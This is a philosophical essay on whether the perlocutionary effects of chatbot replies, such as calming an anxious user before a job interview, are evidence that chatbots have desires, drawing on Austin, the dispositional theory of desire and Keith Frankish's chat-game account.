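# Perlocutionary effects of chatbot replies as evidence of machine desire

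## What Austin and the dispositional theory of desire say

A perlocutionary effect is a change that an utterance causes in a reader's thoughts, feelings or actions. The term comes from J. L. Austin, an Oxford philosopher who studied what people do with words besides describing things. Chatbots seem to have such effects all the time. Suppose a woman tells a chatbot that she has a job interview in the morning and cannot sleep. It replies that she will be fine, that one poor night seldom spoils an interview, and that she might put her notes away and breathe slowly for a few minutes. She feels calmer and goes to bed.

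On a widely held theory, to desire an outcome is to be disposed to act in ways that tend to bring it about. An outcome is a state of the world, such as this reader being calm. On that theory, whether the chatbot wanted her to be calm depends on how it behaves across many conversations, which people can investigate. Austin's work helps to describe exactly what effect the reply had on her, and the theory of desire gives the condition under which the chatbot also wanted that effect.

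### Three acts in one reply

Austin, in *How To Do Things with Words*, distinguished three acts that a speaker can perform with a single utterance. The locutionary act is saying something meaningful. In Austin's analysis, the speaker makes noises, makes them as words of a language in a grammatical order, and uses those words with a certain sense and reference. In the reply, "you" refers to the woman and "tomorrow" to the day of her interview, and the sentence means that she will be fine on that day.

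The illocutionary act is what the speaker does in saying something, such as advising, warning or promising. Austin called this the force of an utterance, and the meaning of the words often does not determine it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts* gives the example of "You'll be more punctual in the future", which might be a prediction, a command or a threat. "You will be fine tomorrow" could be a forecast, but said to someone who lies awake worrying, it offers reassurance. The suggestion about her notes is advice. An illocutionary act also needs uptake, which is the reader's understanding of the words and their force. On Austin's view, a speaker has warned an audience only if it heard the words and took them in the right sense.

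Austin observed that speech often produces "certain consequential effects upon the feelings, thoughts, or actions of the audience", and he called the act of producing them a perlocutionary act. So the chatbot advised the woman in replying, and calmed her by replying. Austin used "in" and "by" to introduce the distinction, but warned that they are not a strict test because English speakers use both words too loosely. A more reliable test is whether a speaker can perform the act just by announcing it. Saying "I advise you to put your notes away" is enough to advise someone, but saying "I hereby calm you" is not enough to calm them.

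The verb "reassure" covers both kinds of act. Austin noticed the same thing about "tempt". A host can tempt a guest with more ice cream, in the sense of offering it invitingly, even if the guest is not tempted. The chatbot has performed the illocutionary act of offering reassurance once the woman understands the reply, but it performs the perlocutionary act of reassuring her only if her worry goes down. A report that "the chatbot reassured the user" may mean either, and only the second meaning concerns an effect.

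A record of the conversation therefore cannot settle the matter. Austin remarked that a judge who hears what a speaker said should be able to decide which locutionary and illocutionary acts took place, but not which perlocutionary ones. The log of this conversation shows that the chatbot offered reassurance, but not whether the woman became calm. If she had typed that she felt better, that would be some evidence, though people also write such things to end a conversation politely.

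A sceptic might object earlier, by doubting that the chatbot performs even the first two acts. Austin allowed that a person can read out a Latin sentence without knowing what it means, and so utter words without using them to mean anything. Perhaps a chatbot is always in that position. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a sleeper who mumbles "I hereby promise to climb the Eiffel Tower" promises nothing, and perhaps a chatbot's advice is likewise not advice. These doubts are serious, but they don't remove the effect, since the woman understands English, took the words as advice and became calmer. It is harder to say whether the sceptic can still deny that the chatbot performed a perlocutionary *act*, which depends on whether such an act needs an intention behind it.

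Austin also observed that speakers can often get the response they want without words, as when someone intimidates another person by waving a stick. A phone call from a friend or a warm drink might have calmed the woman too. Her calm is therefore a state of the world that one can describe without mentioning the reply, and that is the right sort of thing for a desire to be about.

### Wanting as a disposition to act

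The British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe wrote that "the primitive sign of wanting is trying to get." The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) starts from this remark and shows why it fails as a definition. Janet craves a yellow mango, but she has run out and is not willing to go shopping just now. She wants a mango even though she is not trying to get one, and she would get one if it were more convenient. This suggests the simplest dispositional theory of desire, on which an agent desires *p* when it is disposed to act so as to bring about *p*. Here *p* is an outcome, such as that Janet has a mango or, in the other case, that the woman is calm.

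The encyclopedia words the formula for organisms, but the condition mentions neither a body nor feelings, so one can apply it to a chatbot unchanged. Someone may object that the word "act" already assumes an agent, and that a program only produces output. That objection is reasonable, and it also bears on who or what the desire would belong to, but it doesn't justify ignoring the behaviour.

Her calm would be much weaker evidence under other theories of desire. On a pleasure-based theory, to desire something is to be disposed to take pleasure in its seeming to be so. On a goodness-based theory, it is to believe that the thing is good, or for the thing to appear good. Someone who holds the pleasure-based theory could grant that the chatbot calms every anxious person who writes to it and still deny that it wants anyone calm, because their relief doesn't show that the chatbot enjoys it. Effects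 on readers bear on desire mainly through action. The action-based theory is also the most widely held, according to the same entry, so it is a sensible place to start.

Even most supporters of the simple formula think it counts too many things as desires. A woman who stutters is disposed to act so as to stutter, but it would be absurd to conclude that she wants to. Similarly, if a chatbot's long, even-tempered prose made every reader drowsy, the simple formula would imply that the chatbot wants drowsy readers. The usual repair is to include the agent's beliefs. In Robert Stalnaker's version, reproduced in Atheist Ethicist's *On Desire 2018. Part 02* (2018), to desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring it about if one's beliefs were true.

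### What a disposition is

The standard example of a disposition is fragility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* begins with a glass vase, which is fragile because it is likely to shatter or crack when someone knocks or drops it. China cups and old manuscripts share this property. McKitrick (1999), in *The Metaphysics of Dispositions*, calls the fragility of a glass the disposition, the shattering its manifestation, and the striking the circumstance in which it manifests. The vase remains fragile even if it stands on a desk for a century and never breaks.

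For the chatbot, the circumstance would be a message from a worried person, and the manifestation would be a reply suited to calming that person. The disposition would be whatever lasting feature of the system makes it reply this way. The chatbot may have the disposition even when nobody is writing to it and it produces nothing. The disposition can also fail to manifest when a suitable message arrives. People fail to act on their desires because they want something else more, or because they are asleep or drugged. Similarly, if a company put the same chatbot on a billing page and told it to discuss only invoices, it would not comfort an anxious customer.

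It is hard to state precisely which circumstances trigger a disposition. Ordinary words like "fragile" do not mention their triggering conditions, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that philosophers dispute whether anyone can spell them out. Likewise, a chatbot might be disposed to soothe people who say they are anxious, people who show anxiety whether or not they say so, or anyone who writes late at night about sleep. One conversation can fit all three descriptions, but they predict different replies in other conversations.

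Desire also differs from the vase's fragility in what counts as its manifestation. The vase's shattering is itself the manifestation, but when an agent acts on a desire, the manifestation is the action, and the outcome is a result of that action. A reply suited to calming the woman would manifest a desire for her calm even if she stayed awake until dawn, while a reply that calmed her by luck would not. Her calm can therefore be evidence of what the chatbot is disposed to do, but it is neither necessary nor sufficient for the desire, and one good night's sleep is weak evidence.

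### How a chatbot comes to reply as it does

A chatbot runs on a language model, a very large mathematical function that takes in text and gives a probability for each possible next piece of text. Developers first adjust the model's parameters, the numbers that fix its output, until it predicts well what comes next in an enormous collection of human writing. At this stage the model only continues text, and it might follow the woman's message with another worried message, as on an internet forum, rather than with an answer. The next step is training on human feedback, in which people, or models standing in for them, rate sample replies, and the developers adjust the parameters so that the model gives more of the replies that are rated highly. Last, the developer, or a company that builds on the developer's model, writes standing instructions about the chatbot's role and tone, which the model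 receives together with the user's message during use. These instructions ordinarily change only the text that the model continues, not its parameters.

People who rate replies during training usually judge the words, without finding out whether they calmed an anxious reader. Training could therefore give a model a disposition to write soothing sentences but no disposition to make anyone calm. It could equally produce both, since a model that learns what actually calms people may write the replies that raters prefer. We cannot tell which happened from the training procedure alone. The model would behave differently in the two cases only when soothing sentences would not calm the reader.

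### The order of the judgement

It is best to settle what the effect is and what counts as wanting it before measuring anything, because a mistake about either would invalidate the measurement.

1. List the effects. The woman understood the reply, worried less and went to bed, and she may write again the next time she cannot sleep. "It wanted to affect her" is too vague to test until somebody names one of these.

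2. Settle whether an effect needs a speaker who intended it. Austin counted unintended effects. Akhimien (2010), in *Perlocution*, describes the long dispute that followed, in which Kent Bach and Robert Harnish kept the term "perlocutionary act" for effects that the speaker meant to produce. If her calm counted as an effect only when the chatbot intended it, then using that effect as evidence of what the chatbot wants would be close to arguing in a circle.

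3. State the condition for desire and fix the beliefs. The same reply points to different desires depending on what the chatbot takes to be true of its reader. Sent to someone it takes to be frightened, a joke may be a kindness; sent to someone it takes to hate jokes, it looks more like an attempt to annoy.

4. Measure the effects. The woman might have dropped off by midnight anyway. What counts is whether such replies calm people more than no reply, or a different reply, would have done.

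5. Test for aim. Suppose she adds that being told to breathe slowly always makes her more anxious. A chatbot that is disposed to bring about her calm should drop that advice, and one that is disposed only to produce the usual soothing words may well keep it.

6. Separate rival outcomes. A calm reader tends to be a grateful one, so a reply that secures her calm will often secure her approval too, and it will contain gentle wording whatever else it does. To say that the chatbot wanted her calm, one needs cases in which these outcomes diverge.

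7. Find the bearer of the desire. The candidates include the trained model, the character that it presents in this one conversation, and the company that wrote its instructions. The company may want calm customers for reasons of its own, and in that case the reply could serve a desire that is real enough but does not belong to the chatbot.

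## List the effects a reply has on its reader

A dozen things may have followed from the short reply that the woman read the night before her interview. Some are changes in her that a chatbot might want. Others only redescribe what the chatbot did, or have little to do with its words. Listing candidate outcomes therefore requires a way to tell the reply apart from its results.

### One event or two

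Kissine (2008), in *Locutionary, Illocutionary, Perlocutionary*, finds one in the work of the American philosopher Donald Davidson. Davidson's theory of action includes events, which are particular happenings that occur once and never again. A single event can have several true descriptions. When someone votes by a show of hands, she raises her hand and she votes, but only one thing happens. Kissine therefore uses the same letter *e* for the event in both descriptions, with *x* for the voter:

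Raise-hand(*x*, *e*)

Vote(*x*, *e*)

The second description applies only when the right institutions are in place, so a person who raises her arm in a supermarket has probably not voted.

Killing works differently. When Gavrilo Princip killed Archduke Franz Ferdinand, Princip pulled a trigger and the Archduke died. These are two events, *e* and *e′*, and to say that Princip killed him is to say that both occurred and that the first caused the second:

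Pull-trigger(Princip, *e*) ∧ Die(Archduke, *e′*) ∧ Cause(*e*, *e′*)

The sign ∧ means "and". On Kissine's account an illocutionary act is like the vote, and a perlocutionary act is like the killing. So when the chatbot offered the woman reassurance, that was the same event as its writing the reply:

Write-reply(chatbot, *e*)

Offer-reassurance(chatbot, *e*)

Calming her also takes in something that happened to her:

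Write-reply(chatbot, *e*) ∧ Grow-calmer(woman, *e′*) ∧ Cause(*e*, *e′*)

The list of effects consists of everything that can truthfully replace the middle part of that last line, such as "She went to bed." It excludes "The chatbot gave her advice" because that only describes *e* again.

The formula also resolves whether the words or the advice calmed her. Writing those words and giving that advice were one event, so if one caused her calm, the other did too. We should still ask which feature of the event explains her calm.

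Alvin Goldman counts actions more finely than Davidson does, a view Ball explores in *Speech Acts, Actions, and Events*. For Goldman, raising one's arm and voting are two actions, because in a meeting with different rules the arm could have gone up without anyone voting. On his view, one action causally generates another when the first has an effect and the second consists in the agent's causing that effect. The list doesn't depend on who is right, since on both views calming the woman requires a reply, a change in her and a causal link between them.

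The same question about counting does matter for effects on the reader. When the woman put down her phone and got into bed, she also stopped writing to the chatbot. Perhaps that was a single event, but a chatbot could be disposed to get tired people into bed without being disposed to end conversations. If a reader types in bed until three, the first outcome has happened without the second. A desire is for an outcome under some description, so both descriptions belong on the list.

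### Results that are not yet effects

Before any of this, the woman had to understand the reply and take it as reassurance and advice, which is called uptake. Uptake stays off the list, although by the formula alone it would seem to be an effect, since the reply caused her understanding. The chatbot could not have advised her without uptake, but it would have advised her even if she had then ignored the advice. *From recognition to acknowledgement* (2020) likewise argues that a perlocution normally needs more than uptake to succeed, while a promise made to reassure a friend is still a promise if the friend goes on worrying. It is best to record uptake on a separate line above the list, because the effects that depend on the reply's force cannot occur without it.

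A reply may also have what Sbisà (2014) calls a "conventional" effect, a change in what people may or should do with respect to each other. *The Austinian Conception of Illocution and its Implications for Value Judgments* argues that, for Austin, this was the main effect of an illocutionary act, and uptake was only a condition of the act. A promise commits the speaker and gives the hearer a right, while advice, on Sbisà's account, creates loose obligations on both sides. It is doubtful whether a chatbot can take on obligations, but if it can, and the woman now owes its advice some consideration, then her position has changed even if she doesn't think, feel or do anything differently. Ball similarly says that making a promise constitutes the speaker's commitment, whereas a perlocutionary effect is something the speaker's act causes.

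One can usually tell the two apart by asking whether the result could turn out to be void. A wedding does not make a couple husband and wife if one of them was already married, even if everyone acted in good faith. *From recognition to acknowledgement* points out that nobody can annul a perlocutionary effect in this way. If a court ruled that chatbots have no standing to give advice about sleep, lawyers might say that the woman had received no advice, but she would still have had a calmer evening.

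Other verbs, like "reassure", can name either an attempt or its result, so the entries also need careful wording. The philosopher Steven Davis proposed a grammatical test for verbs that name effects, using three sentence patterns that such a verb should fit. *How to test a test for perlocutionary act names* (Tsohatzidis, 2020) showed that "left her entirely unaffected" fits all three, though it describes no effect. The paper's examples suggest a better check, which is to deny the effect and see if that creates a contradiction. "He encouraged her many times, but she was not encouraged" makes sense, so "encourage" can name a mere attempt. "It calmed her, but she was no calmer" is contradictory. The entry "her worry went down" therefore passes the check, but "the chatbot encouraged her to rest" needs rewriting.

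### How the effect gets from the words to the reader

A reply can also affect its reader in ways that have nothing to do with language. Kissine describes a blind and deaf person who is frightened when she feels a stream of air from a speaker on her face. The utterance caused the fright, but few people would call it a perlocutionary effect. He suggests restricting the term to effects that occur because the person perceives the utterance as speech, whether as vocal sounds, words, a meaningful statement or an act such as a warning. If the light of a reader's phone kept her awake, that would be like the stream of air. Asking whether a meaningless pattern of the same size and brightness would have done the same can help identify such effects.

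It is sometimes unclear whether an effect belongs on the list. Shouting "Don't sleep!" can wake a sleeper, but so can clapping, and Kissine leaves open whether the shout should be treated differently when the noise alone would have been enough. The same doubt arises when a late reply makes a phone buzz and wakes the reader. If any buzz would have woken her, it seems sensible to leave the waking off the list, because no choice of words could have made it more or less likely.

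Austin's own definition is also wider in whom it covers. *A Plea for Perlocutions* (Kaufmann, 2016) quotes it as including effects on the audience, "or of the speaker, or of other persons". If the woman's husband slept better because she had stopped pacing, he might count as one of those other persons, but he read nothing, and his sleep would not qualify under Kissine's restriction. A list of effects on the reader can therefore leave him out.

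When an effect comes through language, any of four features of the reply may produce it, and each entry should name the feature that seems responsible.

- Tone. Kissine's example is a listener who can hear that a speaker is angry without understanding a word. A typed reply has no voice, but its punctuation and length can make it seem patient or curt.
- Wording. During the Second World War, Kissine notes, merely overhearing a sentence in German was often frightening, whatever the sentence meant. In the same way, a reader far from home might relax on seeing her first language on the screen.
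- Content. Kissine imagines someone who blushes whenever anyone mentions Mary, whether in a question or a statement. The word "interview" might similarly make the woman's heart race, even in the middle of a comforting sentence.
- Force. She puts her notes away because she takes the sentence about them as advice. As part of a story about some other candidate, the same words might have left her notes where they were.

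Utterances with different illocutionary forces can have the same effect. In an example of Austin's that Kissine quotes, a speaker convinces a listener that a woman committed adultery either by stating that the handkerchief in someone's bedroom was hers or by asking whether it was.

Recording the source of an effect helps to identify which changes to the reply would remove it. If the woman calmed down because she learned that one poor night's sleep seldom spoils an interview, a health leaflet containing the same sentence might have calmed her too. The leaflet would probably have helped less if she calmed down because something seemed to be reassuring her personally.

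### Whether her own actions belong on the list

Going to bed was the woman's own action. According to Kissine, the linguist Yueguo Gu thought that cases like this were a problem for the causal analysis. If a speaker persuades someone to leave the room by telling her to, leaving is her own action, and Gu asked how the speaker could claim to be the agent of it.

Kissine replies that a perlocutionary act requires an utterance, another event and a causal relation between them, and that the other event can be an action by the hearer. He gives the example of Princip, who caused the First World War by pulling the trigger, even though the events that make up a war are actions. For one person to have done something to another, only the first event must be describable as an action.

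This seems right as far as the list is concerned. The woman made the decision to go to bed herself, but partly because of what she had read, so her going to bed can go on the list. Gu could still insist that moving someone by giving her reasons is very unlike moving her with a bullet, and that she keeps a say throughout. That is a fair point about credit and blame, but it does not show that the reply made no difference to what she did.

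Kissine's requirement on the first event applies only to perlocutionary *acts*, so someone who doubts that a chatbot can act can still accept a list of the effects of its replies.

Because the woman has a say in what she does, the list needs separate entries for actions. One cannot infer what a reader did from what she came to believe, or the reverse. *From recognition to acknowledgement* describes a speaker who warns a friend that the neighbourhood is dangerous. The friend may agree and go for a walk anyway because she badly needs some air, or she may think the warning is nonsense and stay at home. Likewise, the woman could have believed every word of the reply and still sat up until two with her notes.

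### Where to stop

The reply calmed the woman, so she slept. Because she slept, she arrived on time, fresh and cheerful, and so she got the job. She could then afford to move house. The reply helped to cause each of these events, so they all count under the formula, which has no cutoff for later effects.

A single utterance can also have several effects at once. *Doing More Than One Thing in Saying* reproduces Austin's example of a man who protests, "You can't do that." He may stop the other person, bring him to his senses and annoy him. Kissine, following Austin, says that an utterance has infinitely many potential effects on its addressee.

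One way to shorten the list would be to keep only the effects that belong to the reply's force. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Langshaw Austin (1911—1960)* explains Austin's distinction between these effects and others. Alerting someone is the "perlocutionary object" of a warning, because a warning does this in virtue of being a warning. Surprising someone by asserting something is only a "sequel", because it has no systematic connection to the assertion's force. By that standard, the woman's calm would stay on the list, but her writing again next week would not. But the distinction is a poor guide to what a speaker wants. Kissine describes a boss who orders an employee to write a letter, knowing that he usually disobeys, so that she can fire him when he doesn't write it. The object of her order is obedience, but she wants him to disobey.

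Sbisà, in *How to read Austin*, argues that the idea of perlocution presupposes a conception of action as responsibility. One could therefore limit the list to effects for which the speaker is answerable. That list would help assign blame, but it would often include effects the speaker never wanted, such as the alarm a doctor causes with a careless remark.

In *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory*, Corvi, Washington and colleagues (2025) treat the harms that language systems cause as perlocutionary effects. They deny that such systems have intentions, so their scheme does not presuppose that a chatbot wants anything. They too say that an utterance can have an unlimited number of effects. A request for the salt may lead someone to pass it, throw it, pour it on the floor or pass the pepper. They draw a more useful distinction between first-order effects, which occur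 when the system produces its output, and second-order effects, which occur afterwards. Their main first-order effect is the entrenchment of a harmful social hierarchy, which changes society more than it changes any one reader. They allow that changes in what people believe and feel can be of either order.

For a typed reply, it makes more sense to time the effects from when the woman reads it, since she might have dozed off before it arrived and read it at seven in the morning. The immediate effects are the changes that occur in her as she reads and takes in the reply, and any changes after that are later effects.

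A workable rule is to list every immediate effect and follow each one forward until reaching an event that a different reply would not predictably have changed. Sleep stays on the list, because a worried reader would have been more likely to lie awake if the reply had been curt or had dwelt on what lack of sleep does to memory. Arriving on time does not belong on it, because that depends mostly on her alarm and the trains, and a woman who is sleeping soundly may also miss her alarm. Getting the job depends on the interviewers and the other candidates. "Predictably" here refers to what such replies tend to do across many readers, since Corvi and colleagues are surely right that one cannot always predict an effect from the utterance and its setting.

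The dispositional theory of desire gives the reason for cutting the chain there. If no reply the chatbot could have given would have made her more likely to arrive on time, its choice of this reply is not evidence about whether it wanted her to. The rule leaves open that a chatbot may want more distant outcomes. If she had asked for practice questions, a good reply would have predictably improved her chances, and "she gets the job" would go back on the list. An outcome that the chatbot wrongly believes it can influence also belongs on the list, provided there is some evidence of the belief.

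### The finished list

Suppose the woman took all the advice and felt grateful and calm. Uptake comes first, meaning that she understood the reply and took it as reassurance and advice. The effects fall under belief, feeling and action. Sleep fits none of these well, because falling asleep is not quite an action, but it fits best beside going to bed. The sources in the third column are reasonable guesses, and comparing different replies could show that some are wrong.

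| Kind | Effect on the woman | Likely source in the reply | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief | She thinks that one poor night seldom spoils an interview | Content | Immediate |
| Belief | She expects to be fine tomorrow | Content and force | Immediate |
| Belief | She comes to regard the chatbot as a help when she cannot sleep | Tone and force | Later |
| Feeling | She worries less | Content and force | Immediate |
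| Feeling | She feels less alone with the problem | Tone and wording | Immediate |
| Feeling | She feels grateful | Tone and force | Immediate or later |
| Action | She puts her notes away and breathes slowly | Force | Later, within minutes |
| Action | She stops writing to the chatbot for the night | Force | Later, within minutes |
| Action | She goes to bed | Force, and her reduced worry | Later, within minutes |
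| Action | She sleeps | Her reduced worry | Later, that night |
| Action | She writes to the chatbot the next time she cannot sleep | Her new opinion of it | Later, perhaps by weeks |

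## Decide whether an effect needs a speaker who intended it

The table records how the woman changed, but not what the chatbot meant to change. Some philosophers would say this leaves out the most important part. On their view, calming someone with words is something a speaker does on purpose, so a chatbot that has no purposes cannot do it. The woman would have become calm after reading some text, as she might have after listening to the rain.

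### Two readings of the perlocutionary

Austin's definition leaves unclear whether a perlocutionary act requires an intention. He wrote that speech produces effects and may do so "with the design, intention, or purpose of producing them". He then added that, "thinking of this", we may say that the speaker has performed a perlocutionary act. The act requires a purpose if "this" refers to the purpose, but not if it refers to the effects.

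Austin's later remarks favour the second reading. He held that a speaker can perform almost any perlocutionary act "with or without calculation". In one of his examples, a speaker deters someone from a plan by telling him, "perhaps guilelessly yet opportunely", what would come of it. She may have meant only to inform him, yet she deterred him. Austin also allowed that an effect may occur when the speaker intends it not to. People describe such cases with adverbs like "unintentionally", which they also apply to actions of every other kind. A man who says he unintentionally frightened a child still admits that he frightened her.

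Kissine treats a perlocutionary act as an utterance causing some further event, and concludes that the speaker's intention has no bearing on whether she performed the act. He cites Bach and Harnish in support. They agree that intended effects are only some of an utterance's effects, and that a speaker can insult or disturb someone without meaning to. But they propose to limit perlocutionary *acts* to the intentional production of effects on a hearer, because they want to explain why the speaker said what she said, and unintended effects don't help with that. They call this limit a stipulation about terms, but not an arbitrary one.

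Both sides can therefore accept that the woman grew calmer and that the reply caused it. They disagree only over whether to call this an act of the chatbot's. Bach and Harnish's usage suits someone who already knows that the speaker had a purpose and wants to find out what it was. Here it is unclear whether the chatbot had a purpose at all, so it makes sense to use "perlocutionary effect" in Austin's wide sense and leave open whether there was an act.

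### Frankish and the chat game

The philosopher Keith Frankish (2024) argues in *What are large language models doing?* that chatbots perform no perlocutionary acts, although their words have many effects on us. He deliberately chooses the theory of mind most favourable to chatbots, which makes his conclusion more interesting than a flat denial.

Frankish starts by separating deep theories of belief and desire from shallow ones. On a deep theory, a belief is an inner state that represents the world and takes part in reasoning. On a shallow theory, beliefs and desires are dispositions of the whole system, much like the trait of conscientiousness. Frankish adopts a shallow theory, partly because people ascribe beliefs to each other without knowing how brains are organised, and partly because it gives chatbots the benefit of the doubt. The dispositional theory of desire is a shallow theory.

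His version comes from the intentional stance, a method named by the American philosopher Daniel Dennett. An observer treats a system as rational, credits it with the beliefs and desires it ought to have given its senses, needs and history, and predicts what it will do. If a thirsty animal can see a pool, the observer expects it to walk there. When this method predicts a system's behaviour well, and no other practical method does, the system really has those beliefs and desires. But the observer should never credit it with more than the predictions require. A thermostat may want something to stay at a certain level, but it has no beliefs about rooms or boilers, because it cannot tell them from anything else.

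Frankish then tries the method on a chatbot. He asked OpenAI's ChatGPT 3.5 where the French novelist Honoré de Balzac got married, and it answered Berdychiv, Ukraine. He then asked less direct questions, starting with whether Balzac was in Rome on his wedding day and where the bride was. It replied that Balzac was not in Rome and that the bride was in Berdychiv too. Finally, he said that Balzac was Sally's favourite author and asked where she should go to visit the town where her favourite author married. The chatbot again answered Berdychiv. Anyone who credited it with the belief that Balzac married in Berdychiv could have predicted the gist of these answers, though not their exact words.

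The transcript is undated, but Frankish presented an earlier version of the chapter in May 2023 and the chapter appeared in 2024, so the exchange comes from an early period of public chatbots. The model was also unreliable. In another trial it placed the wedding in Paris, and Frankish admits that some replies are too incoherent to fit any belief. Later models make fewer such mistakes, which strengthens this step.

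The case for ascribing desires to the chatbot is much weaker. People speak because they want to inform, advise or comfort someone, and Frankish calls these communicative desires. Under the intentional stance, we ascribe the desires that a system ought to have given its needs. People must cooperate to survive and reproduce, so they unsurprisingly want to communicate. Frankish cannot see what a language model would gain by advising anyone. It doesn't maintain or reproduce itself, and its conversations leave its inner workings unchanged. It seems cooperative because developers trained it on text that people wrote for communicative purposes, and because the software feeds it the conversation so far with every new message.

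This leaves a puzzle, since a system with beliefs but no desires would have no reason to say anything. Frankish solves it by comparing the chatbot to a chess computer. To predict a chess computer's moves, we have to treat it as trying to make good ones, but we needn't suppose that it enjoys winning or wants to pass the time. The simplest desire that would explain its moves is a desire to play chess. He proposes that a chatbot likewise wants only to play what he calls the chat game, in which a single player receives text from an unknown source and must produce text that would be cooperative by the standards of human conversation. Frankish takes these standards from the philosopher Paul Grice, who held that a cooperative speaker is informative, truthful, relevant and clear. Instructions can change the rules for a session, for example by asking for fiction or verse.

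Frankish concludes that the only kind of illocutionary act a chatbot performs is making a move in the chat game. It does not advise, warn or apologise, and it performs no perlocutionary acts. He calls chatbots "cognitively rich but conatively bankrupt", meaning that they have a great many beliefs and almost no desires. On this account, the chatbot told the woman that she would be fine because it wanted to play the game and believed this was a suitable move. He presents this as a default position, which he would give up if given strong arguments against it.

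### The missing premise

Frankish argues that because the chatbot has no communicative desires, it performs no perlocutionary acts. This follows only if performing a perlocutionary act requires wanting to affect someone.

Frankish describes a perlocutionary act as producing some further effect on a hearer by performing an illocutionary act. This definition does not require the speaker to intend the effect. He also grants that a chatbot performs one illocutionary act, making a move in the game, and that its outputs comfort and alarm people. By his definition, then, the chatbot performs a perlocutionary act when its moves comfort someone. To avoid this result, he needs something like Bach and Harnish's restriction to intended effects. A reader who prefers Austin's usage could agree with everything Frankish says about needs and desires and still say that the chatbot calmed the woman unintentionally.

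Whether chatbots perform perlocutionary acts therefore depends partly on how the term is defined. Frankish's claim that they lack communicative desires doesn't depend on that definition, and it matters more for judging what the chatbot wanted.

### Whether desires must come from needs

Frankish says that a chess computer has no needs, but he credits it with a desire to play chess. He treats the chatbot the same way. So on his view, a system can have a desire that serves no need, as long as ascribing the desire helps predict what the system does. A chatbot's lack of needs therefore doesn't rule out a desire to calm readers.

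Dennett advises against ascribing more than we need. Frankish claims that the desire to play the chat game already yields all the predictions that the intentional stance can give about a chatbot. If he is right, a desire for calm readers would add no predictions, and Dennett's advice would rule it out. But Frankish's claim is about behaviour, and further observation could prove it false by showing that chatbots sometimes give up an otherwise cooperative reply because it would leave the reader more anxious. The conversation about the interview cannot settle this, because a gentle, relevant answer is both a good move in the game and a reasonable way to calm someone.

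Someone might defend the appeal to needs by saying that the chess computer has desires in name only, because real caring requires a system with something at stake. *Desire homuncularism*, which develops ideas from Dennett's late work and from Terrence Deacon, argues that complex desires must be built out of simpler desires in a system's parts. It compares a stereotypical corporation with a volunteer club. The corporation still pursues profit after replacing an employee, but the club's goals come from what its members want, so they shift as members join or leave. False numbers in a spreadsheet might also satisfy the corporation's goal, whereas a fraud on the club would have to fool each member separately. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, resembles the corporation in this respect, and modern language models may too.

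This supports Frankish's low opinion of chatbot desires, but the condition concerns how a system is organised, and *Desire homuncularism* allows that a non-biological system could meet it. The condition is also much more demanding than the dispositional theory. A corporation that acts so as to make a profit, year after year and whoever works there, plainly has a desire under the simple formula. Anyone who accepts that formula would need a separate reason to insist that the parts must also have the desire in miniature.

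Training on human feedback might supply a substitute for needs. It leaves a model with dispositions that earned good ratings, much as natural selection left animals with dispositions that helped their ancestors survive. Frankish regards this training as practice at the chat game, because it brings replies closer to what users prefer. He could add that the training stops before the woman writes, so nothing is at stake for the model when she does.

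That last point seems weak. A well-fed cat will still stalk a bird because selection and upbringing have shaped it to do so. A man with severe amnesia may want to cheer up a visitor even though he will forget her within ten minutes and learn nothing from the visit. Desires can outlast the needs that explain them, and they don't require the agent to change with each encounter.

The suggestion that training on feedback only produces better players of the chat game is harder to answer, since raters mostly judge words. Dönmez and Falenska (2026), in *I understand your perspective*, compared counter-arguments written by people and by three language models, looking for signs of purposes such as conveying knowledge, building trust or signalling similarity. All three models conveyed such purposes effectively, often more so than the human writers. Dönmez and Falenska think that training on human preferences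 tunes models to mirror how people communicate. This is weak evidence about desire, since a skilled player would also write text that seems to be trying to build trust.

*Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) even counts the training methods as a reason for doubt. Chatbots make approximately optimal choices according to a learned model of reward, and the paper argues that this makes the basis of their choices less transparent, and so makes communicative intentions harder to attribute to them. But while a lack of transparency makes it hard to tell what a system is aiming at, it is not much of a reason to think that the system has no aim. On a shallow theory, we would look for the aim in the system's behaviour anyway.

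### Chatbots that do more than talk

Frankish asks whether the chat game, if it explains everything a chatbot writes, might also explain everything a person says. Why, then, credit people with wanting to inform and comfort each other? He replies that the game might be enough if we looked only at what people say. But people also do much more than speak, and much of what they do is systematically related to their words, so we need a wider range of desires to explain all their behaviour. A friend who tells the woman not to worry may also make her some tea, turn down the radio and offer to drive her to the interview.

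Frankish notes that the chat game, unlike the language games described by Ludwig Wittgenstein, leaves out actions such as bringing someone an object. That was a fair description of programs that could only answer in text, but many chatbots can now also search the web, run other programs, change a calendar and send messages. Suppose the woman had given her chatbot access to her phone, and that after telling her not to worry about oversleeping, it set an alarm, checked that the alarm was on and silenced her notifications until morning. These actions go beyond conversation and fit with what the chatbot said.

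A defender of the chat game could answer that a chatbot uses a tool by writing a command for other software to carry out, so setting the alarm was just another good move made in text. This has some force, but the fact that the command is text doesn't show what the chatbot wanted. A person who books a taxi through an app also produces only text, and we still assume she wants a taxi. How the system behaves when the command fails is better evidence. If the alarm did not save, a chatbot that wanted it set would try again or find another way, while one that wanted only to produce a cooperative message might just report the failure accurately.

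So tool use weakens Frankish's contrast between chatbots and people, by his own reasoning. It is weaker evidence that a chatbot wants the woman to be calm. Chatbots mostly use tools for files, searches and bookings, and persistence in those tasks would be evidence of desires about those things. To support a richer desire about her, the chatbot's non-linguistic behaviour would have to vary with how she was feeling. Where a chatbot can only write replies, Frankish's point about parsimony stands until someone finds replies that the chat game fails to predict.

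Frankish also anticipated chatbots that remember their users. Replika, a companion chatbot, collects information about individual users and adjusts its replies to them. He is willing to credit such a system with beliefs about its users, but sees no reason to credit it with communicative desires. That seems right if memory is the only evidence, because knowing that breathing exercises make the woman anxious would be equally useful to someone who wished to upset her.

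### Starting from effects

Suppose we followed Bach and Harnish and counted only intended effects as the results of perlocutionary acts. An argument for the chatbot's desire might then run like this:

1. The chatbot performed the perlocutionary act of calming the woman.
2. Nobody performs that act without intending to calm someone.
3. Whoever intends to calm someone wants her to be calm, at least as a means to something else.
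4. So the chatbot wanted her to be calm.

The argument is valid, but it cannot persuade anyone who doubts its conclusion. To know that the first premise is true, we would have to know that the chatbot intended to calm the woman, and by the third premise, intending to calm her includes wanting to. Her report that she felt better would not help, because it would be the same whether or not the chatbot intended to calm her.

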